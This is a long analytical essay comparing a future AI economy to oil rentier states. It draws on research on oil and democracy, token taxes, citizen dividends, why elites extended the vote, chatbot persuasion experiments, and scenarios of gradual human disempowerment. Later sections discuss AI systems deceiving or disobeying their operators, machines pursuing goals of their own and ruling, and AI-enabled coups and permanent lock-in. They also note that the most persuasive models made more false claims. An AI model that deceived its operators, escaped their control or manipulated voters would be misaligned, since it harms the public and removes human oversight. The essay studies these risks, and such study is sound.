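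Andersen and Ross think oil income began to harm democracy because governments started receiving more of the profits. Until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept much of the money. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or forced better contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove this explanation without better data on nationalisation. Their estimates also depend on when they assume the change happened. A large rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by one point over five years if they assume 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assume 1984. Lall, who used a statistical method to fill gaps in the data, also found a harmful effect only after the nationalisations.

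*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the average for the group. Fifteen years after the peak, their scores were about nine percentage points higher than that trend would predict. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy grew and elections became more competitive. Something else may have caused these changes, but it would have had to coincide with oil peaks in many different countries.

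Smith and Waldner still doubt that oil is a general curse. They argue that the evidence comes overwhelmingly from the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the pattern disappears after they correct for survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic. Mexico and Indonesia moved from dictatorship to democracy while producing a great deal of oil, and oil revenue arguably funded decades of democracy in Venezuela. Ross's own results partly support this objection. When he controlled for whatever else the Arabian Peninsula states have in common, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant.

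*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that was more than trivial but varied with region and countries' institutions. The most defensible reading is that oil has helped some dictatorships survive since about 1980. There is much less evidence that it has turned established democracies into dictatorships, and Andersen and Ross cite studies that find no average effect on democracies. The oil record therefore gives people in autocracies more reason to worry about AI income than it gives people in Sweden or Canada.

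### Norway and Oman

When Norway found oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to its finance ministry, points out that it also had a capable civil service with little corruption, working courts and journalists who watched the government, so he is cautious about recommending its methods to other countries. Drago and Laine report that *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this harm.

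Norway is a hopeful case for the many countries that would enter an AI economy with elections and courts in place, because its institutions have withstood large oil revenues. But it does not show whether such institutions would last in a state that did not need its people. About 70 per cent of Norway's state revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and its hospitals, ministries and army all need Norwegians to staff them.

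Dictators have also used oil money in very different ways. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single ruler for decades, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money.

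Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Rulers build clinics and schools to prevent a revolt if the threat is credible, and otherwise keep the money. Drago and Laine object that a ruler can withdraw these benefits later. They also expect AI surveillance and armed drones to make revolts less threatening. If they are right, an oil state policed by machines would look more like Equatorial Guinea than Oman.

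### Where AI income differs from oil

Oil states sell most of their oil to foreigners, whereas AI companies sell much of their output to local shops, hospitals and households. If people lose their wages, those customers have less to spend, so governments and AI companies would have a selfish reason to keep money in people's hands. This weakens the comparison with oil states for as long as ordinary people do most of the buying. Drago and Laine expect this difference to stop mattering eventually, because companies and governments could trade energy, chips, land and machines among themselves.

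AI income also depends on chips, electricity and skilled staff. A government that angers the countries that make its chips could lose its revenue within a few years as its machines age. This dependence restrains rulers, but it mostly gives leverage to foreign suppliers and a small number of engineers. Oil companies need specialists too, and Beblawi's definition of a rentier state already allows for a few people who produce the rent.

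Who owns the income matters more. If private companies keep the profits from AI, governments may be in the position of oil states before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the money and oil had no clear effect on democracy. But citizens would not necessarily gain from the government's weakness. Under the old tax bargain, whoever paid had a voice. A government that got most of its revenue from five AI companies would have to bargain with those five, as the rulers of Kuwait once did with the merchants, and everyone else would be left out.

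Many countries would have no large AI companies to tax. Their governments could lose income tax as machines replaced workers, while the profits went abroad. A government would gain little by bargaining with people who had no income to tax, so it would probably make deals with foreign companies or governments instead. The study of falling oil production might suggest that governments become more democratic as they get poorer, but the governments in that study could turn to citizens who still had jobs.

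Income from AI is also easier to move abroad than income from oil. A company can send computing work to a data centre in a country with lower taxes in seconds, and shift its profits almost as easily. The data centres are harder to move because they take years to build and need a lot of power. Competition between countries for AI companies could keep tax rates low everywhere. Drago and Laine fear that a country that taxed these companies heavily to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind its rivals.

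AI could also replace the soldiers and clerks whom an oil ruler still needs. Two other differences make the problem worse than the resource curse. First, oil adds to what people earn, at least at first, and leaves them able to earn a living, whereas AI that replaced workers would bring in revenue by taking over the work that people paid taxes on. Second, AI does not run out, so no government would have to prepare, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to, for a time when it needs its taxpayers again.

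The differences make the argument weaker for the next few years, while people still earn most of the income and do most of the buying, and stronger for a later period in which they do neither. Nobody has observed a country in that period, so the oil studies can't show how large the effect would be.

### Taxing AI use

Governments could replace some of the lost revenue by taxing AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend research into a token tax. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes, and companies commonly charge by the token. Under a 10 per cent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The customer's country would collect the tax, so Argentina could tax the use of a model that runs in Texas. A tax on profits would miss much of this money, because companies can record their profits in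 countries with low tax rates.

The government would need a reliable count of the tokens. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the AI companies' figures. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use, an idea they borrow from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's inner workings. They concede that only this last method would work at present. An AI company can divide the same text into tokens in several ways, hide some of the model's reasoning, or secretly use a cheaper model. A business that runs a free model on its own computers receives no bill.

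The design has two weaknesses that better auditing would not fix. First, to avoid discouraging investment, it exempts AI that businesses use to make other products. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI agents would therefore owe nothing on their tokens, although the paper presents the tax as a way to stop the tax system favouring machines over staff. Second, revenue depends on the price of tokens. A 10 per cent tax on the bill raises half as much if competition halves that price, yet the paper argues that a token tax, unlike a tax on the number of calculations, would bring in steady revenue as models became more efficient.

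Small countries may also be unable to keep such a tax. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed the revenue of its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together in groups, such as the European Union, because a group is harder to punish.

A token tax could pay for pensions, schools and support for people without work. It would do less for citizens' political influence, because they would provide the money only as customers. If they protested by using less AI, the government would lose some of the tax on household use, but people who relied on AI for medical advice or dealing with officials would find the protest hard to sustain. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after people who no longer fund them.

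### Public ownership and dividends

A government could instead own part of the AI industry and save or share out the profits. Norway's oil fund is the usual model. It holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for every Norwegian. Politicians have agreed to spend only about 3 per cent of it a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. The money pays for public services through the ordinary budget, which parliament debates every year.

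Andersen and Ross's work shows that oil began to protect dictators at about the time their governments took it over from foreign companies. Public ownership of AI companies carries a similar risk, because the government would gain both the money and the machines and would no longer have to bargain even with shareholders. This might be acceptable in Norway, where voters can remove the people who manage the fund. In a dictatorship, private or foreign ownership might leave the ruler weaker, though it could leave the public no better off.

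Paying the profits directly to citizens would keep some of the money out of ministers' hands. Alaska has paid residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, but legislators refused to pay it. Although Alaskans had come to regard the dividend as theirs, the law allowed politicians to reduce it whenever the state needed money.

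Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development has proposed that oil states recreate the tax bargain by paying oil money out to everyone and then taxing it as ordinary income, so that the government has to ask citizens for the money back. The same plan could work with revenue from AI. If a government paid out 100 and taxed back 40, citizens who withheld half of the tax would cost it 20. But the government would not need citizens' cooperation if it could deduct the tax before making the payments, or simply pay out less. The plan therefore restores citizens' leverage only if someone other than the government controls the payments, or if courts can force the government to pay in full.

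The main objection to all payments from the state is that they can make citizens depend on a government that does not depend on them. A government needs taxes from workers, who need wages and public services, but it may need nothing from someone who lives on a state dividend. In a dispute, that person could lose the rent money within a month, while the treasury would save whatever it stopped paying. A ruler could suspend payments only to people who attended a protest, and their neighbours would see the risk of joining the next one.

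Drago and Laine similarly warn against trusting any arrangement in which people are comfortable but have no power. They would rather keep people economically useful, with AI tools that help workers instead of replacing them.

The objection is less convincing in a working democracy. Millions of pensioners already live mostly on payments from the state, and governments that try to cut those payments often lose elections. Few pensioners could hurt the economy by refusing to work, so most of their influence comes from their votes.

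## Whether the vote would protect people who had no other leverage

British pensioners won a dispute with their government in 2025 using little except their votes. In July 2024 the new Labour government had announced that about ten million of them would lose the winter fuel payment, worth up to £300 a year. Labour lost heavily in local elections the following May, and within weeks ministers promised to restore the payment to about nine million people.

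If pensioners can do this, a whole population living on income from machines might be able to too. Citizens of democracies could still vote after losing their jobs, and they could elect governments that taxed the machines' owners and ordered the state to serve the public. This is the most serious objection to the idea that people would lose power over a state that no longer needed them.

### Why votes might be enough

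Power often has little to do with strength or usefulness. A shareholder can live on the profits of a factory she has never visited and could not defend, because courts and police enforce her ownership. Voters have a stronger claim, since the government they elect commands the police and sets taxes. It can force AI companies to pay, so it does not depend on their goodwill, and the people who receive the money need not be useful to anyone.

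Machines might even make elections matter more. Officials can delay a policy they dislike, and generals can overthrow the government that announced it. Machines that reliably followed the law and the elected government would do neither.

The end of conscription also supports the objection, because neither Britain nor the United States took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963, and Parliament lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 six years later. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973.

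But those men still worked and paid taxes, and no country has yet held elections in which almost nobody had any other leverage. Pensioners are a minority, but they have working children, and most workers expect to retire. A government that cancelled elections to avoid paying pensions would have to deal with those workers, and with soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. The essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* argues that parties, courts and civil society grew strong in industrial societies, where citizens could make trouble for rulers who ignored them, and might not work the same way in other societies. How well the vote alone would protect people depends partly on why rulers granted it.

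### Democracy as a concession to the threat of revolt

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that fear of revolution led a rich elite to give votes to poor people who would then tax it. In the paper's model, the poor can revolt only in certain years, for example during a slump or after a lost war. The elite could buy peace in those years by handing out money, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes. The vote is more convincing because it lets the majority set taxes in quiet years too.

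Suppose national income is 100 a year and the poor receive 40. A revolt would destroy 40 per cent of the economy and leave the poor with 60. With the vote, they would tax the elite and receive 65. The elite could pay them the extra 25 without giving them the vote, but would do so only in dangerous years. If one year in ten is dangerous, the poor average 42.5, far less than the 60 they could get by revolting, so the elite has to offer the vote. If nine years in ten are dangerous, they average 62.5 and have no reason to revolt.

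A frequent threat of revolution therefore makes democracy less likely, because it makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while Britain and France extended the vote. They later corrected the formal proposition behind the result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction. If surveillance and machine forces removed the threat altogether, the elite in the model would offer neither money nor votes.

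### When revolt would pay

The model assumes that a revolt always succeeds, so it cannot show what happens when machines make success less likely. A simple version can include this. Let *e* be the elite's share of income, *d* the share of the economy that a revolt destroys, and *p* its chance of success. If failed rebels get nothing, revolt pays the poor only when

$$p(1-d) > 1-e$$

The left side is what they can expect from a revolt, and the right side is what they already have.

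| Elite's share of income | Chance of success needed if revolt destroys 40% | Chance needed if revolt destroys 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 67% | Revolt never pays |
| **90%** | 17% | 50% |
| **99%** | 1.7% | 5% |

If the elite has 60 per cent of income and a revolt would destroy 40 per cent of all income, the poor need better than a two-thirds chance of success for revolt to be worthwhile. If the elite has 90 per cent, the poor need only about a 17 per cent chance, because they have less to lose and more to gain. An economy in which most income goes to the owners of machines would therefore give people more reason to revolt. But surveillance and machine forces could reduce their chance of success below even that lower threshold. If it fell to 5 per cent, the poor could expect an average of 3 per cent of the original income from revolting, compared with 10 per cent from staying quiet.

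A revolt might also destroy more of an AI economy than of an older one. Rebels who seize farmland can grow food on it, but the owners of a data centre could disable it remotely, or the rebels might not know how to run it. Rebels would therefore need a higher chance of success for a revolt to be worthwhile.

The thresholds also depend on the assumption that failed rebels get nothing. If they kept half their former income, the thresholds in the first two rows would fall from 67 to 50 per cent and from 17 to 9 per cent. If they lost everything and the government also punished their families, the thresholds would rise. The formula also leaves out caution. Someone living comfortably on a state dividend would probably not risk it for a one-in-six chance of becoming six times richer. An elite could therefore prevent revolt quite cheaply by keeping everyone comfortable, even in a very unequal country.

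### How people can lose the vote or its effect

The model of 2000 also assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back, but in France they did. All French men gained the vote after the revolution of 1848, and a law of 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte restored it when he seized power in 1851, then ruled as emperor while his officials managed the elections.

Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) added coups to the theory. Argentina's universal male suffrage took effect in 1912, but coups ended democracy there in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and it last returned in 1983. In the paper's model, very unequal countries tend to move in and out of democracy because a poor majority votes for high taxes, which give the rich more to gain from a coup. Suppose a coup costs the elite half a year's income. An elite that earns 60 and pays 6 a year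 in extra tax would recover the cost in five years. One that earns 90 and pays 27 would recover it in 20 months. AI could shorten that time further if machines made coups cheaper.

The elite can also leave elections in place and still get its way. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, explain how an elite can use its actual power, such as wealth or weapons, to offset citizens' formal power. In simplified form, they measure citizens' power in a democracy as

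$$C = s + \omega + \eta$$

Here *s* is the effect of what citizens spend on politics, *ω* is their ability to act together, which varies from year to year, and *η* is the advantage that democratic institutions give them. The elite prevails if its own investment in bribery, party capture or armed groups is worth at least as much as *C*. Replacing workers and soldiers with machines would probably reduce *s* and *ω*, even if the constitution stayed the same. The elite would then have to overcome little more than *η*.

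A larger *η* does not always help, because it makes democracy worse for the elite, who may respond by investing more in actual power. But Acemoglu and Robinson also find that democracy can become permanent if democratic institutions are strong enough.

The main historical example is the American South. Black men gained the vote after the Civil War, and many voted and held office while federal troops remained in the region. Planters and their allies then used violence, intimidation and new voting rules to regain control. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, even though the constitutional amendment protecting their right to vote was still in force.

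Agriculture relied on Black southerners' work throughout, but this did not protect them. Landowners kept them poor, restricted their movement and made it dangerous for them to organise.

### What history shows about the franchise

Much of the evidence that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution comes from Britain. Riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866, a year before a reform expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, as saying that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey and make errors in presenting the evidence. A critic quoted in Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*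 says that large demonstrations often failed to produce any obvious reform.

A government's fear of revolution is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in neighbouring countries as a proxy. These could alarm a government whatever was happening at home. In Europe from 1820 to 1938, one more revolutionary event nearby was associated with a two-percentage-point increase in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a suffrage reform (for example, a yearly chance of about 5 per cent instead of 3 per cent). Countries close to a revolution might have been readier for reform anyway, but to explain the whole result, such unmeasured differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured factors, which included income, education and war.

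Adam Przeworski reached a similar conclusion about poor men in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), which uses data from the whole world. He found that the poorer classes "fought their way into the representative institutions". He is less convinced by the German example. Germany gave men a broad right to vote when it unified in 1871, which does not fit the claim that its elite offered welfare instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson reply in effect that the vote meant little, since landlords controlled rural voters and parliament could not appoint ministers. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because they can then dismiss an extension of the vote that doesn't fit by calling it ineffective.

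Military service had its own effect on the franchise. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examines 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote. It estimates that a country without conscription had about a 1.5 per cent chance of extending the male franchise in a given year, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime. The estimates rest on only 47 extensions, and Przeworski found that the size of the armed forces never mattered. Both results may hold, since an army can be large without conscription.

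Ingesson and colleagues did not find the pattern they would expect if soldiers had won the vote by threatening their rulers. Reforms did not cluster after wars, when armed men came home, and conscription had no clear effect on democratisation beyond the vote. Nor did it protect democracies from coups. They think governments gave men the vote so that the men would accept conscription as fair. Vesperoni's explanation, in *Democracy and International Conflict*, is that elites strategically hand decisions about military spending to poorer citizens, who will arm more heavily because they pay less of the tax for weapons. On either account, an army of machines would remove a reason for granting the vote, but people who already had it would not necessarily lose it.

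Women's suffrage fits the threat theory worst. Women did not take up arms against the state to win the vote, as Teele (2020) points out in *Women & the Vote*. In about 44 per cent of the countries that granted women the vote, women gained it gradually, after some men already had it. She argues that politicians in these countries supported reform when they faced close elections and expected women to vote for their party. Organised campaigns helped by showing politicians which women would vote and for whom. In 32 countries for which she has data, left-wing, centrist and right-wing leaders presided over the reform about equally often.

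Acemoglu and Robinson accept that their theory does not explain women's suffrage, which they attribute in Britain mostly to changing social values. They add that women's suffrage had little effect on how much the rich paid to the poor. Votes on how to share the income from machines would cost the machines' owners much more than women's suffrage cost the rich, so the owners would have more reason to resist. Women also had some leverage. Ingesson and colleagues say Parliament extended the vote to some British women in 1918 mainly because of their part in the war effort.

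History gives the objection some support, because competition between parties can win rights for people who pose no threat of revolution. But the politicians who competed for women's votes already answered to male voters, who worked, paid taxes and could fight. The historical record doesn't show how parties would behave if none of their voters had that kind of power.

### Whether voters would make up their own minds

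Elections protect people only if voters can judge who is acting in their interests. That judgment would matter more if voting were their only leverage, because anyone who could steer their votes would face no other resistance. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI can change people's political views.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before three national elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). About two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people discussed the candidates with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In experiments with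 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, chatbots shifted opposition voters by about ten points.

In a larger set of experiments, on political issues instead of candidates, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, 2025). A model optimised for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed with its position. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models worked mainly by giving people a lot of information, and they also made more false claims.

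These participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, which most voters would not do for a political campaign. Zhongren Chen and colleagues accounted for this in a 2025 study of 10,417 people. They found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people encountered them. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for traditional methods, but concluded that campaigns could reach far more people with traditional methods.

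A rough calculation shows why reach matters. Suppose half of all voters oppose the government, a conversation persuades 10 per cent of participants to switch sides, and 40 per cent of those are still persuaded on polling day. If 5 per cent of opponents have such a conversation, 0.1 per cent of the electorate changes its vote. If 60 per cent do, because the conversations take place inside an assistant they use every day, 1.2 per cent changes its vote. Since each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, this shifts the margin by 2.4 percentage points, enough to decide a close election.

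Rival parties with rival chatbots might largely cancel each other out, as their advertisements often do, but not if one company or the government controlled the assistant that most people used. Social media already gives a few companies some of this influence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to spend seven weeks in 2023 with either a chronological feed or one chosen by the platform's algorithm. People who switched to the algorithm's feed became more conservative on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back.

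Democracies have survived much manipulation. Researchers cited in *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* classified as bots about 43 per cent of the accounts participating in one set of posts about the 2020 American election, but the losing president still left office. An honest AI assistant could also make voters harder to deceive, for example by explaining what a 900-page budget would do to their pensions.

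### When rights outlast the leverage behind them

A right can survive for centuries after it has stopped giving anyone power. British monarchs can still legally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708, and nobody needed to abolish the veto once using it had become unacceptable. The same could happen to the vote in a machine-run state, where elections could be regular and honestly counted but change very little. The survival of the vote would therefore be poor evidence that people still had influence.

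The vote can protect people only if politicians who ignore voters can lose office. This requires at least two parties with a real chance of winning, and a losing side that expects to compete again. A party may accept a few years out of power when losing means higher taxes, but it has more reason to resist leaving office when losing could mean giving up control of the machines that produce most of the country's income.

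Someone must also enforce the result. Black southerners' votes counted while federal troops protected them, and counted again after 1965, when the federal government began to enforce the Voting Rights Act. In both periods, people outside the South had the power to protect those votes and were willing to use it. In a machine-run state, the enforcers would be machines. They could make the vote more secure than it has ever been by obeying the lawful winner, or make it worthless by obeying the sitting president regardless of the result.

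Countries with long-established elections have an advantage because their politicians and officials are used to handing over power. Most oil-rich democracies have stayed democratic, which suggests that this habit can survive when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for money. The first hard test would probably come when a government that commanded an automated police force and army lost an election. Until then, a country could hold several peaceful elections without learning whether its voters could remove a government determined to stay.

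## Whether power would pass to a few people or to no one, and whether it could be taken back

People could lose one kind of influence over the state and keep the others. A government that no longer needed conscripts might still have to bargain with dockers. Losing several kinds at about the same time would be more dangerous, because each loss can make the next harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. In their account, economic power shapes political decisions and culture, which in turn alter the economy.

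### How one loss could lead to the next

Suppose a freight company replaces half its drivers with software and its profits rise. It spends some of the extra profit lobbying the transport ministry to drop the rule that every lorry must carry a human driver. The drivers' union, which has lost half its members and their subscriptions, can't match the campaign. The ministry drops the rule, the remaining drivers lose their jobs, and the treasury loses their income tax.

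The finance minister makes up the shortfall by taxing the companies that supply the software, so the government now has a reason to help them grow. The government also buys their AI agents to save money in its own offices. By the time those agents draft the next transport bill, the officials who might have objected have left, and the former drivers can no longer put pressure on the government by holding up deliveries. Some former drivers may not want to object, if they have come to rely on AI companions and dislike restrictions on them.

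A remedy for one loss can make another worse. If ministers use the new tax to pay the drivers a generous allowance, the drivers can pay their rent, but they will depend on the government, which depends on the software companies. Anyone who votes to slow automation will also be voting to shrink the fund that pays the allowance. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of side effect when people use one institution to repair the damage done by another.

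Mutual reinforcement doesn't have to end in total loss. Suppose people's influence over the economy falls by 10 points out of 100, and each point they lose in the economy costs them *r* points in politics, and the reverse. Politics falls by 10*r*, the economy by a further 10*r*², and so on. The total loss in the economy is

$$10\,(1 + r^2 + r^4 + \dots) = \frac{10}{1-r^2}$$

as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.5, people lose about 13 points. If it is 0.9, they lose about 53, and if it is 1 or more, they lose everything. Nobody has measured *r*. It could also fall if people react, because the same links can work in their favour: voters who still have influence can elect a government that keeps the driver rule, and the drivers' wages can then pay for the union's next campaign.

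Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards a permanent loss of influence needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not support the others. If five steps each have an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a one in three chance of happening. But other chains could lead to the same result, so blocking this one would not remove the danger.

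### A few people in command

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks a small group could end up in control without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she described a scenario in which companies and governments have AI systems equivalent to millions of extra workers, and use them to make deals, turn the public against their opponents and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Inside each organisation, loyal AI systems replace employees until a handful of people direct all the work.

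She doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. In her scenario, party insiders choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group sets foreign policy, decides what to invest in, and influences what the public believes.

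Large projects still need large human workforces. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Hadshar adds that even a billionaire can't turn money into labour quickly, since people have particular skills, refuse some jobs and are hard to coordinate in very large numbers, but an AI workforce could grow as fast as its owner could buy computing power.

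The world is a long way from having power concentrated in a single country or company. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

### No one in command

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that he thinks any party in office would face so much competition that it would have to disempower the population. He expects that politicians would promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, fail, and lose to others who made the same promises. This worries him more than the possibility that one party will take power and keep it.

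Duvenaud compares future rulers and owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings, who once had absolute power, became figureheads.

The comparison with kings has two weaknesses. First, English kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne to an invasion that leading politicians had invited. Second, the people who displaced kings and aristocrats could own factories, command armies and sit in Parliament themselves. An AI system that runs a factory for its shareholders doesn't keep the profits, so it is less clear how the shareholders would lose them.

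Duvenaud answers that ownership might not mean much to people who neither produce anything nor understand the economy they own. They would rely on a government run by machines to enforce their property rights. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that they would lose everything, and that they might go on collecting a small share of the income forever.

### Whether the machines obey, and whom

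People who expect power to concentrate object to the idea that it could pass to no one. If a president's AI advisers are honest and competent, they will warn her that she is losing control, and she can order the systems to change course, as she has every reason to do. On this view, people could lose control of the state only if AI systems deceived or disobeyed their operators. Otherwise someone would still be in charge, and the danger would be that too few people held power.

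Those who expect power to pass to no one reply that a warning is not enough. Three rival leaders might all know that they would be better off keeping people in control, yet fail to agree on who should give up what. One of them might even knowingly accept a bargain that keeps him rich and powerful for life and lets the machines take over afterwards. Those who hold this view also think the other side exaggerates how much power leaders have now. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it.

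Part of this dispute is about what obedience means. If the treasury's AI agents obey the president personally, the result is close to a dictatorship, and many officials and citizens would fight the change while they still could. If the agents follow the treasury's own rules and targets, they may all work as designed while no minister can redirect them. Competition also matters, because a leader with no close rivals can slow down at little risk.

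| | One government or company far ahead | Several close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems do what their operators intend** | A few people rule and can change course | A few people give the orders, but rivalry limits which orders they can afford to give |
| **AI systems pursue goals of their own** | The machines rule | Machines compete with one another, and people have little say |

The two camps disagree most about the upper right-hand cell. Rivals with obedient machines could escape it if they found a way to trust one another, which AI might provide. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that states could jointly build AI systems that embody a compromise and give them the military means to enforce it. Hadshar worries that a few rulers could use such deals to divide the world's resources among themselves permanently. An agreement that let rulers slow down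 could therefore also make it impossible to remove them.

### Comfort without influence

Relative disempowerment, in which people lose their say but may live well, could last a long time. Duvenaud expects it to begin pleasantly, with cheaper goods and much better services. People might live in luxury apartments for years while the machine economy grows around them. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs, would come later if land, energy or something else became scarce and they had to compete with machines for it.

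Suppose a family's income doubles every ten years, but the cost of its land doubles every five because machines can use the land more and more profitably. Land takes 5 per cent of the family's income at first, 40 per cent after 30 years, and all of it after about 43, when the family loses its home. Yet the family is best off only ten years before that, after about 33 years, when the money it has left after paying for land peaks at five times its original income.

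A government could prevent this by reserving land for people, and the cost would be a shrinking share of a growing economy. But someone with power would have to want to. Duvenaud imagines officials who come to see a family's acre as a selfish waste, because the same resources could support millions of digital minds they consider more deserving. 80,000 Hours accepts that most people could be richer than today's richest, but only "if the powerful chose to allow it".

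Politics could also turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment before anything became scarce. Duvenaud argues that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job and plenty of time, the state could not survive as much protest as it tolerates now, so it would restrict civil liberties. Wiblin pointed out a tension in this, since people would lose their freedom because they had become too good at using it. People who lived on state payments might also turn against one another, since a larger payment to one group could mean less for the rest.

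80,000 Hours notes, however, that autocrats repress people partly to stay in power. A ruler whom nobody could remove would have no rational need to torture dissidents or censor newspapers, though he might do it out of spite or fanaticism. If both arguments are right, the worst period would be when rulers had machines to enforce their orders but did not yet feel safe.

### How autocracies have ended

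Autocracies have ended when rulers died, successors changed course, supporters defected, crowds revolted or foreign armies invaded. Machines would remove some of these causes more easily than others.

A dictator's death can lead to political change. Joseph Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, had denounced him. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, since most lose office in other ways.

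An AI system could study a ruler for years, question him about difficult cases, and, after his death, judge new situations as he would have. But his successors could switch it off unless the army obeyed the system rather than them.

Automation would do most to stop defections, because machines that obeyed only the regime would replace the soldiers and officers who might defect. It would also make revolts harder. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant government could stay in power without controlling everything its people did, as long as it watched them closely enough to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival organisation of similar strength. A junta's members could still quarrel over who commanded the machines.

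Foreign rivals are the hardest cause of a regime's fall to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries defeated it. No one conquered the Soviet Union, but Caplan argues that party members lost faith when they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A machine-run state would still face such pressures unless there were a world government or the remaining powers made a deal that none could break. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time if AI protected it.

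The fall of a regime would not necessarily return power to the public. If one machine-run state conquered another, people in the defeated country might only exchange one set of machines for another. Even a friendly new government would need people who knew how to run its offices. Sahoo argues that institutions could in theory rebuild such expertise but would not pay for it, because emergencies and automated systems would need the same money. This is too strong as a general rule, since governments sometimes rebuild after wars, but a new government would be tempted to keep the old machines running if it could.

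### What permanent lock-in would take

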